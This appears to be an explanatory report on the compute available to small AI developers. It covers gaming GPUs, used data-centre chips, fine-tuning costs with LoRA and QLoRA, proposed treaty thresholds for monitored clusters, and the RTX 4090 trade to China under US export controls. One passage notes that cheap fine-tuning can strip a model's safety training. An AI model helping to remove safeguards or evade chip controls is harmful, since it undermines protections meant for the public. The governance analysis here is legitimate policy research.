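# Gaming cards, used AI chips and rented GPUs: computing power that small developers get without customer checks

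## Compute, graphics cards and why buyers are rarely checked

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel, and from similar processors designed only for AI. The largest developers own or rent hundreds of thousands of these chips. A start-up, a university group or a hobbyist needs far fewer, and can buy gaming cards from a shop, used data-centre chips from a reseller or former cryptocurrency-mining machines, or rent strangers' GPUs by the hour over the internet. Sellers in these markets rarely check who their customers are, because graphics cards are consumer products and government controls so far deal mainly with exports and very large installations.

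### What a GPU does for AI

A modern AI model is a neural network, in practice a very long list of numbers called parameters. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies the input by large tables of these parameters and adds up the results, layer after layer. The multiplications inside one table do not depend on each other, so a chip can do thousands of them at once. A central processor, the general-purpose chip in every computer, has a handful of fast cores and works through the table slowly, while a GPU has thousands of simpler cores. Chip makers developed that design for video games, where every pixel needs its own small calculation, but it also suits neural networks. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a primer from a research institute that collects data on AI hardware and models, traces the data-centre GPUs of Nvidia, the market leader, back to graphics chips.

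Training repeats a cycle in which the model makes a prediction and the computer measures the error, calculates how much each parameter contributed to it, and adjusts every parameter slightly. Pretraining starts from random parameter values and repeats this cycle over a very large body of data. Fine-tuning continues the cycle with an existing model on a smaller dataset, such as medical records or a company's own code. Running the finished model, called inference, needs only the prediction step.

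According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article on regulating AI by the compute that goes into it, fine-tuning and similar refinements take far less compute than pretraining, and a single request to a finished model takes far less than a training run. A popular service can still answer so many requests that they use several orders of magnitude more compute in total than training did. A small developer has few users, so it needs little compute to answer their requests. More importantly, it can often avoid pretraining by downloading the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which are available to anyone, and fine-tuning them. A handful of chips can therefore achieve more than the compute needed for pretraining would suggest.

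### Speed, card memory and interconnect

A chip's speed is the number of calculations it can do per second, which depends on how precisely it stores each number. Games mostly use 32-bit numbers. On those, Nvidia's specifications rate its RTX 4090 gaming card (2022) at about 83 trillion operations per second and its H100 data-centre chip at about 67 trillion. AI developers can use less precise 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and on those the H100 is faster. It is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with about 661 trillion for the RTX 4090. Much of the public confusion about how close gaming cards come to "real" AI chips comes from people quoting speeds for different number formats.

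A card's memory limits the size of the model it can hold. Training needs memory for the parameters and a good deal of working data. If these don't fit, the developer must pick a smaller model, store the numbers at lower precision, or split the job across several cards. The H100 has 80 GB of memory, the RTX 4090 has 24 GB, and the 4090's successor, the RTX 5090 (2025), has 32 GB. The H100 also moves data in and out of its memory roughly three times as fast as the RTX 4090.

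GPUs that train one model together exchange data through links called the interconnect. Each card has to share its results with the others at every step, so slow links leave fast chips idle. H100s inside one server exchange data over Nvidia's NVLink at 900 GB per second. Nvidia left NVLink off the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, which use a PC's ordinary expansion slot, at 64 and 128 GB per second respectively.

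H100s and gaming cards differ far more in price than in speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each. Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 at $1,599 and the RTX 5090 at $1,999. Three RTX 4090s match the raw speed of one H100 and, at list prices, cost less than a sixth as much. H100 buyers pay largely for memory, links and a design meant for continuous server use.

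### Counting in FLOP, TPP and H100-equivalents

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Researchers measure training runs by the total number of FLOP, usually written as a power of ten. For example, 10^24 FLOP is a trillion trillion operations. FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works. *The role of compute thresholds* compares total FLOP to the distance a car travels and FLOP per second to its speed.

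Total processing performance (TPP) is the score that the United States uses in its export controls on chips. It corrects for number formats by multiplying speed by bit length:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second) × (bit length)

The factor of two is there because a multiply-accumulate step is one multiplication and one addition. The H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 989.5 trillion such steps, and 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. A National Law Review article on US chip rules gives the same figure. Scher and colleagues get 15,824 and a web version of their proposal gives 15,840, because they start from the 16-bit speed and round it to 989 and 990 trillion, respectively.

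The TPP formula counts only "non-sparse" speed, which matters for gaming cards. Nvidia advertises the RTX 4090 at 1,321 trillion AI operations per second, but that figure assumes 8-bit arithmetic in which the chip can skip half the work because so many of the values are zero. Without that assumption, the speed is 660.6 trillion, and the TPP is 660.6 × 8, or about 5,285. Nvidia's figure for the RTX 5090 is about two and a half times as high, at 3,352 trillion, partly because it uses 4-bit numbers. Halving that figure for sparsity and multiplying by 4 gives a TPP of 6,704, about 27% higher than the RTX 4090's.

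An H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware with the same peak performance as one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments, calculates H100-equivalents from 8-bit speed, and the ratio of TPP scores gives the same values for the four chips below. The A100, the H100's predecessor, is common on the used market.

| Chip | Card memory | Link to other GPUs | TPP | H100-equivalents |
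|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 900 GB/s | 15,832 | 1.00 |
| A100 | 40 or 80 GB | 600 GB/s | 4,992 | 0.32 |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 64 GB/s | 5,285 | 0.33 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 128 GB/s | 6,704 | 0.42 |

Measured in H100-equivalents, the RTX 4090 beats the A100, but people who train large models on many chips would not accept that ranking. Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy because it is based on paper specifications, and in November 2026 it introduced an index for running models that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The choice of index makes a large difference. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents are still the best common measure available, but they make gaming cards look more capable than they are.

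### The scale of the frontier

Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest training run with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers seldom publish these numbers, and Grok 4 dates from July 2025, so newer models may well have used more. Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI places above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Some strong open-weight models used much less compute. Scher and colleagues cite about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

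The largest clusters have grown more slowly than the runs, by a little over threefold a year. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, found that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI puts the record at the start of that period at 80,000 H100-equivalents. If the trend continued, the record would be about 700,000 by June 2026, equal to the raw speed of some two million RTX 4090s. Which data centre is currently the largest depends on whether the ranking uses power or computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic first, at about 1,037 megawatts, while Cottier, comparing computing capacity in the same month, treats Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest.

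Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. If the past year's 2.6-fold growth continues through 2026, the number running should be near 40 million by the end of the year. Epoch AI's sales data cover only dedicated AI chips, so these figures exclude the gaming cards in people's homes, and this report has no estimate of how many of those do AI work.

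### Why policy looks at the sellers of chips

A government that wants to know who is building powerful AI could in principle track training compute, researchers, data or software. *The role of compute thresholds* argues that compute is better suited to regulation than the other three because a developer cannot do without it, can estimate it before training starts, and can have the figure verified afterwards. The chips are also physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship and power. Researchers, data and software are all hard to count, and data and software can be copied for free.

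Few companies make AI chips. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of a lithography machine needed to produce those processors. "Vast majority" may overstate Nvidia's position. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI data, puts Nvidia's share at a little over 60% of total AI compute, with Google's and Amazon's own chips making up most of the rest. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five large cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

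This argument is strongest at the factory and weakens with each later sale. TSMC has few customers, an Nvidia distributor has many, and a shop has thousands. Someone selling a second-hand card online may not know the buyer's real name. Small developers buy from shops and second-hand sellers, where counting is hardest and each sale matters least.

### The argument over small clusters

One approach is to exempt small buyers from checks. *The role of compute thresholds* argues that, because a cutting-edge model costs millions of dollars in compute, a high threshold for training runs catches the dangerous models and spares small companies, academics and individual researchers. The same reasoning applies to hardware, and US export officials have taken a similar approach. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, posted a rule on renting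 out chips that starts at 12 million TPP, which the National Law Review converts to 758 H100s.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would set the threshold about a hundred times lower. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that anyone who builds superintelligent AI with present methods will cause human extinction, and suggests that international monitoring should begin above eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. Article II of the draft treaty on the book's website would require governments to move every "covered chip cluster" into a declared and monitored facility. It defines such a cluster as any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents that are in one place or connected by fast links or a shared workload. A footnote acknowledges that this is twice the limit the book considers clearly safe, but judges it likely safe for some time yet. In November 2025, Scher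 and colleagues at Soares and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a fuller version that adds a second threshold, 1,280 GB of total card memory, to stop people from splitting one training run among many small sites.

The treaty's limit of 16 H100s is based on how long training runs would take. The treaty would require approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP and forbid those above 10^24. At half of peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years, so an unmonitored group could do a little training but would find a prohibited run impractical. *Article V* of If Anyone Builds It adds that very few individuals own that many H100s, and that owning some old game consoles would not put anyone over the limit. It also allows that the limit might have to drop to eight.

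The two-year figure does not apply to fine-tuning existing models, which is the kind of work small developers do. The paper version sets a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for that work. At the same pace, the owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could exceed that limit after 73 days.

People who find the line far too low can point out that sixteen H100s would need about a thousand years to match Grok 4's training run, and that Grok 4 has not caused a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues answer that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year as methods improve. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP now would take 10^24 in under six years. *The role of compute thresholds* cites a slower pace, equivalent to a doubling of compute every nine months, at which the same drop would take almost seven years. Either way, the case for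 watching small clusters depends mostly on a forecast about algorithms. Scher and colleagues would also restrict AI research, because they think ordinary consumer computers would otherwise eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and consider it morally undesirable to try.

They also say that a data centre with 10,000 chips is probably easy to find, that finding one with 1,000 is uncertain, and that below 100 it may become "quite difficult". Their own threshold therefore falls in the range where they expect inspectors to struggle.

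It is unclear from the treaty whether top gaming cards would count towards the 16. It defines AI chips as circuits designed primarily for AI, which seems to exclude gaming cards, but it also names GPUs as an example and includes hardware that its owner can effectively repurpose. After the book appeared, critics complained that its supporting material compared the H100 with ordinary processors, which make it look thousands of times faster, even though owners of strong graphics cards would hit the limit first. One of the drafters largely agreed. He replied that the gap between the H100 and the best consumer GPUs was probably less than tenfold. He expected the treaty to cover desktop GPUs marketed for AI, but he held this view weakly and would leave the definition to the treaty's technical body. The paper version partly settles the question. Because there is no bright line between AI chips and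 others, it would require monitoring of any chips that can train or run AI and together exceed the threshold.

On that reading, 48 RTX 4090s or 38 RTX 5090s in one building make a covered cluster. Either set would have cost about $76,000 at launch prices, far below the half-million dollars the drafters cite to reassure hobbyists. The cards alone would draw nearly 22 kilowatts, so the owner would still be a small business or a very committed enthusiast rather than an ordinary gamer. These cards reach the speed limit before the memory limit, but the memory limit does affect old data-centre chips. Seventeen used 80 GB A100s exceed the 1,280 GB limit, while it would take 51 to reach the speed limit. The drafters also want governments to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor purchases above one H100-equivalent, which a single order of three RTX 4090s just exceeds.

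## One gaming card: what a developer can train at home

An RTX 4090 or RTX 5090 provides about a third or two fifths of an H100-equivalent, respectively, far below any limit in the draft treaty. Pretraining a modern language model on one such card is impractical, but the card works well for fine-tuning. Methods published since 2021 let its owner adapt models with up to about 33 billion parameters overnight, for a dollar or two of electricity. The card's memory determines which models the owner can fine-tune, and its speed determines how much text they can use.

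### Why full fine-tuning does not fit

Consider an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Nearly all of those parameters are weights, the numbers in the model's tables. In full fine-tuning every weight can change, and the card has to hold three things for each one. The first is the weight itself and the second is its gradient, which measures how a small change in the weight would change the error. The third is the optimiser state, running averages of past gradients that the software uses to decide how far to move the weight. With 16-bit weights and gradients, and the two 32-bit averages that the popular Adam optimiser keeps, the sum is:

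memory ≈ parameters × (2 + 2 + 8) bytes

Eight billion parameters therefore need 16 GB for weights, 16 GB for gradients and 64 GB for the optimiser state. The total is 96 GB, more than even an H100's 80 GB. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) gives a requirement of more than 780 GB for a 65-billion-parameter model, which is the same 12 bytes per parameter. Developers can save space by storing the running averages in 8 bits each, but the 8-billion-parameter model still needs 48 GB. At 12 bytes per parameter, an RTX 4090 has room to fully fine-tune a model of about 2 billion parameters and an RTX 5090 one of about 2.7 billion, before counting any working data.

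### LoRA and QLoRA

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this by freezing the original weights and training small extra tables beside them. In each layer, an ordinary model multiplies an input X by a table of weights W. LoRA adds a second term:

Y = XW + s × X × L₁ × L₂

Here s is a fixed scaling factor. If W has h rows and o columns, L₁ has h rows and r columns and L₂ has r rows and o columns, where r is a small number such as 16. With r = 16 and a table of 4,096 by 4,096, W holds 16.8 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ together hold r × (h + o) = 131,072, or 0.8% of that. The card needs to store gradients and optimiser state only for these small tables, which developers call adapters. Dettmers and colleagues treat adapters equal to 0.2% of the original weights as common practice. For the 8-billion-parameter model that is 16 million numbers, which need about 0.2 GB at 12 bytes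 each. Adding the 16 GB of frozen weights gives 16.2 GB, which fits on an RTX 4090 with almost 8 GB to spare.

QLoRA also compresses the frozen weights, from 16 bits to 4. Four bits can distinguish only sixteen values, and evenly spaced values would waste many of them, because most weights in a trained model lie close to zero. QLoRA spaces the values to follow a bell curve, so that each one stands for a roughly equal share of the weights. Each block of 64 weights also needs a scaling constant, which costs an average of 0.5 bits per weight. Compressing the constants too brings this down to 0.127 bits. The formula for the frozen weights becomes:

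memory ≈ parameters × 4.127 ÷ 8 bytes

That is 4.1 GB for 8 billion parameters. To compute a layer, the card unpacks its weights to 16 bits, multiplies, and discards the unpacked copy. Real software uses somewhat more memory than the formula predicts. Dettmers and colleagues measured 5,048 MB for the compressed weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 3.6 GB from the formula. Scaling their measurement up to 8 billion parameters gives about 5.8 GB.

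| Method, 8 billion parameters | Frozen or trained weights | Gradients and optimiser state | Total before working data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16 GB | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| LoRA | 16 GB, plus small adapters | under 0.2 GB | about 16.2 GB |
| QLoRA | 4.1 GB by formula, 5.8 GB scaled from a measurement | under 0.2 GB | about 4.3 to 6 GB |

Working data takes up the rest of the card's memory. In the same 7-billion-parameter test, with one example at a time, the gradients passing into the adapters took 567 MB, over twenty times as much as the adapters themselves. Gradient checkpointing, which discards intermediate results and recalculates them when they are needed, cut this to an average of 18 MB per example. QLoRA can also move the optimiser state into the PC's main memory when the card runs short. With these savings, Dettmers and colleagues could fine-tune a 33-billion-parameter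 model on a 24 GB card and a 65-billion-parameter one on 48 GB, which is one reason some workshops rebuild RTX 4090s with more memory. *ModuLoRA* (2023) works with weights of 3 or even 2 bits. At 2 bits, the weights of a 65-billion-parameter model take about 16 GB.

There is good but limited evidence that compression reduces quality only slightly. Dettmers and colleagues found that QLoRA matched ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning when they put adapters on every layer of weights, but not when they followed the usual practice of putting them on only some layers. Their main comparisons with full fine-tuning covered models of up to 3 billion parameters, much smaller than the ones that make QLoRA attractive. For larger models, they compared QLoRA with 16-bit adapter training on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and also ran chatbot tests. Their 33-billion-parameter chatbot, Guanaco,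 took less than 12 hours to train on one consumer card and scored 97.8% as well as the ChatGPT of 2023 on a set of chat prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. They warned that such benchmarks did not reliably measure chatbot ability. In their tournament, GPT-4 finished more than 300 rating points ahead of every model they trained.

### How long a fine-tuning run takes

Language models process text in pieces called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. A standard approximation gives the work of training on them:

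operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For every token, the prediction step takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating the gradients takes about four more, two to trace the error back through the layers and two to work out the change to each weight. LoRA skips the last two for frozen weights, but gradient checkpointing adds two by repeating the prediction step, so six operations remains a fair estimate for a home developer who uses both.

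Training the 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, about as much text as 75 long novels, takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^7 = 4.8 × 10^17 operations. An RTX 4090 has a peak speed of about 330 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and at that speed it would finish in 24 minutes. No training run reaches peak speed, because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data, and how far short runs fall varies a great deal.

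Avinash (2025), in *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs*, measured fine-tuning speed on an RTX 4060, a mid-range gaming card with 8 GB of memory. The test trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a few thousand short instructions with answers. Three sets of settings processed 360, 500 and 628 tokens per second. The best result equals about 5.7 trillion operations per second by the formula, or 9% of the card's 16-bit peak. Avinash credits the differences to the optimiser and the number format, but the runs also differed in maximum sequence length, and two of them in batch size (how many examples the card handles at once), so the results don't show how much each change contributed. Avinash also concludes that training on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens is feasible on 8 GB, but the examples averaged only about 164 tokens, so this is a weak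 test for long documents.

Expert code on better hardware runs much closer to peak speed. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, released nanochat, a compact set of programs that trains a small chatbot from scratch. The model in one user's copy has 560,988,160 parameters, and training processed about 1.08 million tokens per second on eight H100s. Each H100 performed 454 trillion operations per second, or 46% of its peak. A smaller run on a single H100, which processed about 9.4 billion tokens in five hours, reached 39% of peak.

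If an RTX 4090 also ran at only 9% of its peak, it would do about 31 trillion operations per second and need 4.3 hours for the 10 million tokens. At 46%, it would need 53 minutes. A home developer with standard software and small batches will probably get closer to 9% than 46%. An RTX 5090 would cut either time by about a fifth.

The RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts, and a whole PC perhaps 600. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for the run would cost between 11 and 52 cents. Avinash's figures give a similar cost. They work out to about 0.15 joules per token for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scales up to 2.2 kilowatt-hours, or 45 cents, for the larger job. The comparison is rough, because Avinash could not read the card's power draw and assumed 95 watts.

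Ten million tokens is also more than many fine-tuning jobs need. Dettmers and colleagues got better chatbots from 9,000 well-chosen conversations than from 450,000 examples of a more general kind, and concluded that the quality of the data mattered far more than the amount. Fine-tuning methods also keep needing less computing power, and *AQLoRA* (2026) presents a faster method aimed at older and smaller GPUs. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, so these improvements also reduce the computing power needed for harmful adaptations.

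Compute limits are far above what this kind of work uses. The draft treaty's limit for changing existing models is 10^23 operations, about 200,000 times as many as in the example. An RTX 4090 would have to run continuously for at least 21 years to reach it.

### What pretraining would take

The same arithmetic rules out pretraining anything close to a frontier model. A run of 10^25 operations, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, would take an RTX 4090 about 2,100 years at 46% of peak speed and about 10,000 years at 9%. Even at the faster speed, the electricity would cost over $2 million. According to an Epoch AI researcher's comment on *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recent large runs often take up to 90 days. Finishing in that time would take between 8,500 and 42,000 cards, and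 more in practice, because pooling cards over ordinary connections slows training.

A developer with one gaming card also can't train a small model of modern quality. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 operations, 1.5 million times as many as in the fine-tuning example. One RTX 4090 would need at least 150 years to do them.

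Better methods will reduce the compute needed for a given ability, but how fast is disputed. One RTX 4090 can do roughly 10^21 to 5 × 10^21 operations in a year. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, what takes 10^25 operations today would take 10^21 in a little over eight years. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, another LessWrong post, gives a median estimate of 16-fold a year and a mean of about 60-fold, which would shorten that to 3.3 or 2.2 years. These rates describe developers catching up with abilities that others have already reached, which is easier than reaching them first. The author also concedes that missing compute figures for closed models may have made the decline look steeper. Any model trained this way would still have to fit in the card's memory.

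Hobbyists can now pretrain a model of roughly 2019 quality. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy on the cost of matching GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The original training run took 168 hours on 32 of Google's AI chips and cost about $43,000. In January 2026, nanochat beat GPT-2's score on a combined set of 22 tests in 3.04 hours on eight rented H100s, for about $73. By March, contributors had cut the time to 2.02 hours, mostly by switching to better training text.

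Another project, the NanoGPT speedrun, is a contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI abilities, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. In May 2026 three Yale students lowered it to 81.2 seconds, as one of them describes in *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026). Their change saved 0.6 seconds and came after dozens of failed experiments. METR cautions that lessons from a model this small may not carry over to models with over 100 billion parameters.

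None of these pretraining runs used a gaming card. The last column below converts them to one RTX 4090 using H100-equivalents, but this is optimistic because it ignores the RTX 4090's smaller memory.

| Run | Hardware | Time | Cost | One RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 1.5 billion parameters, 1.7 million tokens (Avinash) | RTX 4060 | 58 minutes | about 2 cents of electricity | about 11 minutes |
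| Fine-tuning, 33 billion parameters (Dettmers and colleagues) | one consumer card | under 12 hours | under $1.50 of electricity | under 12 hours |
| NanoGPT speedrun, 124 million parameters (djdumpling) | eight H100s | 81.2 seconds | about 54 cents at $24 an hour | about 32 minutes |
| nanochat at GPT-2 level (Willison) | eight H100s | 3.04 hours | about $73 | about 3 days |
| Copy of *nanochat*, 561 million parameters | eight H100s | about 10.5 hours (planned) | about $250 | about 10 days |

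Memory should not stop anyone from repeating the last run at home, since 561 million parameters at 12 bytes each need 6.7 GB. NVIDIA publishes a guide to running nanochat on two of its DGX Spark machines, small desktop computers for AI work, and says to allow up to five days. The resulting chatbot is a teaching exercise, though. The 561-million-parameter copy scored 32% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 5.5% on a set of school maths problems.

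### How far single-card models trail the frontier

The same developer can get far more ability by downloading a finished model. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models that fit on one top gaming card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. It counted a model as fitting if the card's memory could hold the weights at 4 bits, a store of the conversation so far, and about 2 GB of overhead. This gave a limit of about 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. These limits are close to the sizes that QLoRA can handle, so a gaming card's owner can fine-tune models about as large as the card can run.

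The lag depends on the test. It averaged 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, and 6.3 on a combined index from the firm Artificial Analysis. On LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, it was 12.4 months. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 reached 75%. By August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 was at 85%.

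The longer lag on LM Arena is probably closer to what users experience. Epoch AI warns that the real-world lag may be longer because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. It also assumed conversations of about 8,000 tokens. Models that reason at length can produce 20,000 in a single answer, which would raise the memory needed for the conversation from under 7 GB to about 15 GB and leave less for the model. On the other hand, Epoch AI counted only models that fit entirely in card memory. An owner who accepts slow answers can run a larger one by moving part of it into the PC's main memory.

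Epoch AI's data end in August 2025, so the estimate is more than a year old. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of general ability has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a lag of 6 to 12 months corresponds to roughly 7 to 14 points. It is less clear whether single-card models have kept pace. AI Engineer (2026) reports a talk in which Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as able as GLM 5.2, one of the largest open-weight models of 2026, would run on a single RTX 5090 in about 18 months, by late 2027. Osman called this conservative. Taken literally, his forecast puts single-card models at least 18 months behind the large open-weight ones, a longer lag than Epoch AI measured behind the overall frontier. Because this is one practitioner's forecast, Epoch AI's older measurement is still the better guide.

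### How many of these cards exist

Nvidia does not publish sales by model, so the best public evidence comes from Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. Its owner, Valve, surveys the hardware of users who agree to take part. The RTX 5090 had a 0.41% share in April 2026, according to The FPS Review's *Trends from the April 2026 Steam Hardware Survey* (2026). The RTX 4090 had 0.96% in an older survey, according to Digital Trends' *The RTX 4090 is more popular on Steam than any AMD GPU*. Cards of any make with 24 GB of memory, including the older RTX 3090 and AMD's RX 7900 XTX, had 2.32% in November 2026, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026).

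These percentages change from month to month by more than sales can explain. The 24 GB share fell by 3.08 points between October and November, which would mean that more than half of those cards disappeared in a month. ITHome attributes that month's shifts in memory sizes to the spread of new mainstream cards, but owners don't replace hardware that quickly. The mid-range RTX 5070 had climbed steadily to 2.23% by November 2025, according to HotHardware's *GeForce RTX 5070 Cracks Top 10 GPU List In Steam Survey* (2025). It then jumped to 9.42% in February 2026, a figure 3DTested questions in *Nvidia's RTX 5070 seemingly crushes memory shortages to reign supreme* (2026), and was back at 2.86% by April. The RTX 5090 rose from 0.36% to 0.6% in a month at the end of 2025, according to Tech4Gamers' *Steam Hardware Survey Records First-Ever Appearance of AMD Radeon RX 9070 GPUs*, but had fallen four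 months later.

Valve admitted in February 2026 that it had misreported the memory of some cards (NewMaxx, 2026, *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam hardware survey findings*). Accounts of the same month also disagree. *November Steam Survey* (Schroth, 2026) puts the RTX 5070 at 3.78% for October, while ITHome's November figures imply 3.56%.

Estimating the number of cards from their share on Steam requires a count of Steam's users. More than 36 million people have been on Steam at the same moment, and Valve counted 132 million monthly players in 2021. The RTX 5090's April share plus the November share of 24 GB cards is 2.73%, or about 1 million cards on the first count and 3.6 million on the second. Using October's share of 24 GB cards instead would roughly double both estimates. The first count is surely too low, since most owners aren't online at once. The second includes people with several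 accounts, but neither covers cards in workstations and home servers that never run Steam. A range of 1 to 4 million is reasonable, and the true number could well be higher.

If 1 to 4 million cards were all as fast as an RTX 4090, they would provide 330,000 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents. That is 2% to 8% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents of dedicated AI chips that Epoch AI estimates were running at the end of 2025. The actual share is lower because some of the cards are slower RTX 3090s. Most of these cards spend their time running games or switched off. For customer screening, the number of owners matters more than the total speed, because each owner can fine-tune a model of the kind Epoch AI tested. Checks on new buyers would miss the million or more people who already have a card.

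## The trade in RTX 4090 cards to China

The United States has controlled exports of the RTX 4090 to China since late 2023, but it does not check who buys gaming cards domestically. Anyone can still buy the card in shops in Los Angeles, Singapore or Kuala Lumpur. Some of these cards end up in China, where workshops rebuild them for AI servers. In August 2025 US prosecutors charged two people who ran a small Californian company, ALX Solutions, with exporting AI chips, including RTX 4090s, without a licence. The court documents describe what the company told a supplier and what that supplier could have noticed.

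### How a gaming card crossed the control line

BIS's first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, covered a chip only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, went on sale the same month. Its TPP was high enough, but its expansion slot runs at 64 GB per second, so the rule did not cover it. Nvidia then made versions of its data-centre chips with slower links for Chinese customers. BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the link requirement. The RTX 4090, with a TPP of 5,285, was then 10% above the threshold and fell under 3A090, the same control code as the H100.

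The 2023 rule is still less strict on gaming cards. If the maker did not design or market a chip for data centres, its exporter can use a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter tells BIS about the shipment 25 days in advance, and BIS can object. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, stresses that the exception is at BIS's discretion. It concludes that Chinese buyers probably have partial legal access to high-end gaming cards, plus some illegal access.

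Gaming cards with a TPP below 4,800 don't need the exception, and Nvidia has designed cards to stay under that limit. In December 2023 it launched the RTX 4090 D for China, with 11% fewer processing cores, which brings the TPP down to about 4,700. The RTX 5090 D followed in 2025 at about 4,750, compared with 6,704 for the ordinary RTX 5090. Both had as much memory as the originals, although Nvidia later replaced the RTX 5090 D with a 24 GB version. A Chinese developer who bought an RTX 4090 D therefore lost about a tenth of the speed and none of the memory, which is a small loss for the home fine-tuning described in the previous section.

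The RTX 4090's status appears unchanged in late 2026. According to a law firm's 2026 advisory on Mondaq, 3A090 is still among the codes that cover most GPUs, and various licence exceptions are available. The Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 rule that would have extended chip controls to much of the world, and had not replaced it when the advisory appeared. In December 2025 it approved exports of some advanced data-centre chips to China, mainly the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory. A Chinese company with an approved supplier can thus legally obtain a chip three times as fast as the RTX 4090.

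### Nvidia's ban on data-centre use

Nvidia also restricts how its gaming cards are used. A graphics card needs a driver, the software that lets a computer's operating system control it. Since the end of 2017, Nvidia's licence for the GeForce driver has prohibited use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. This is a contract term between Nvidia and the user, so breaking it is not a crime.

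Nvidia can plausibly enforce the licence against a cloud company that advertises racks of RTX 4090s, but has much less power over an anonymous server owner in Shenzhen who downloads the driver for free. IAPS lists the licence among the practical obstacles to using gaming cards for large AI jobs, because it limits access to support and warranty, but expects that a substantial engineering effort could overcome these obstacles. An Nvidia spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China* said that diverted products would get no service, support or updates, but this is unlikely to deter someone who has already had the card taken apart.

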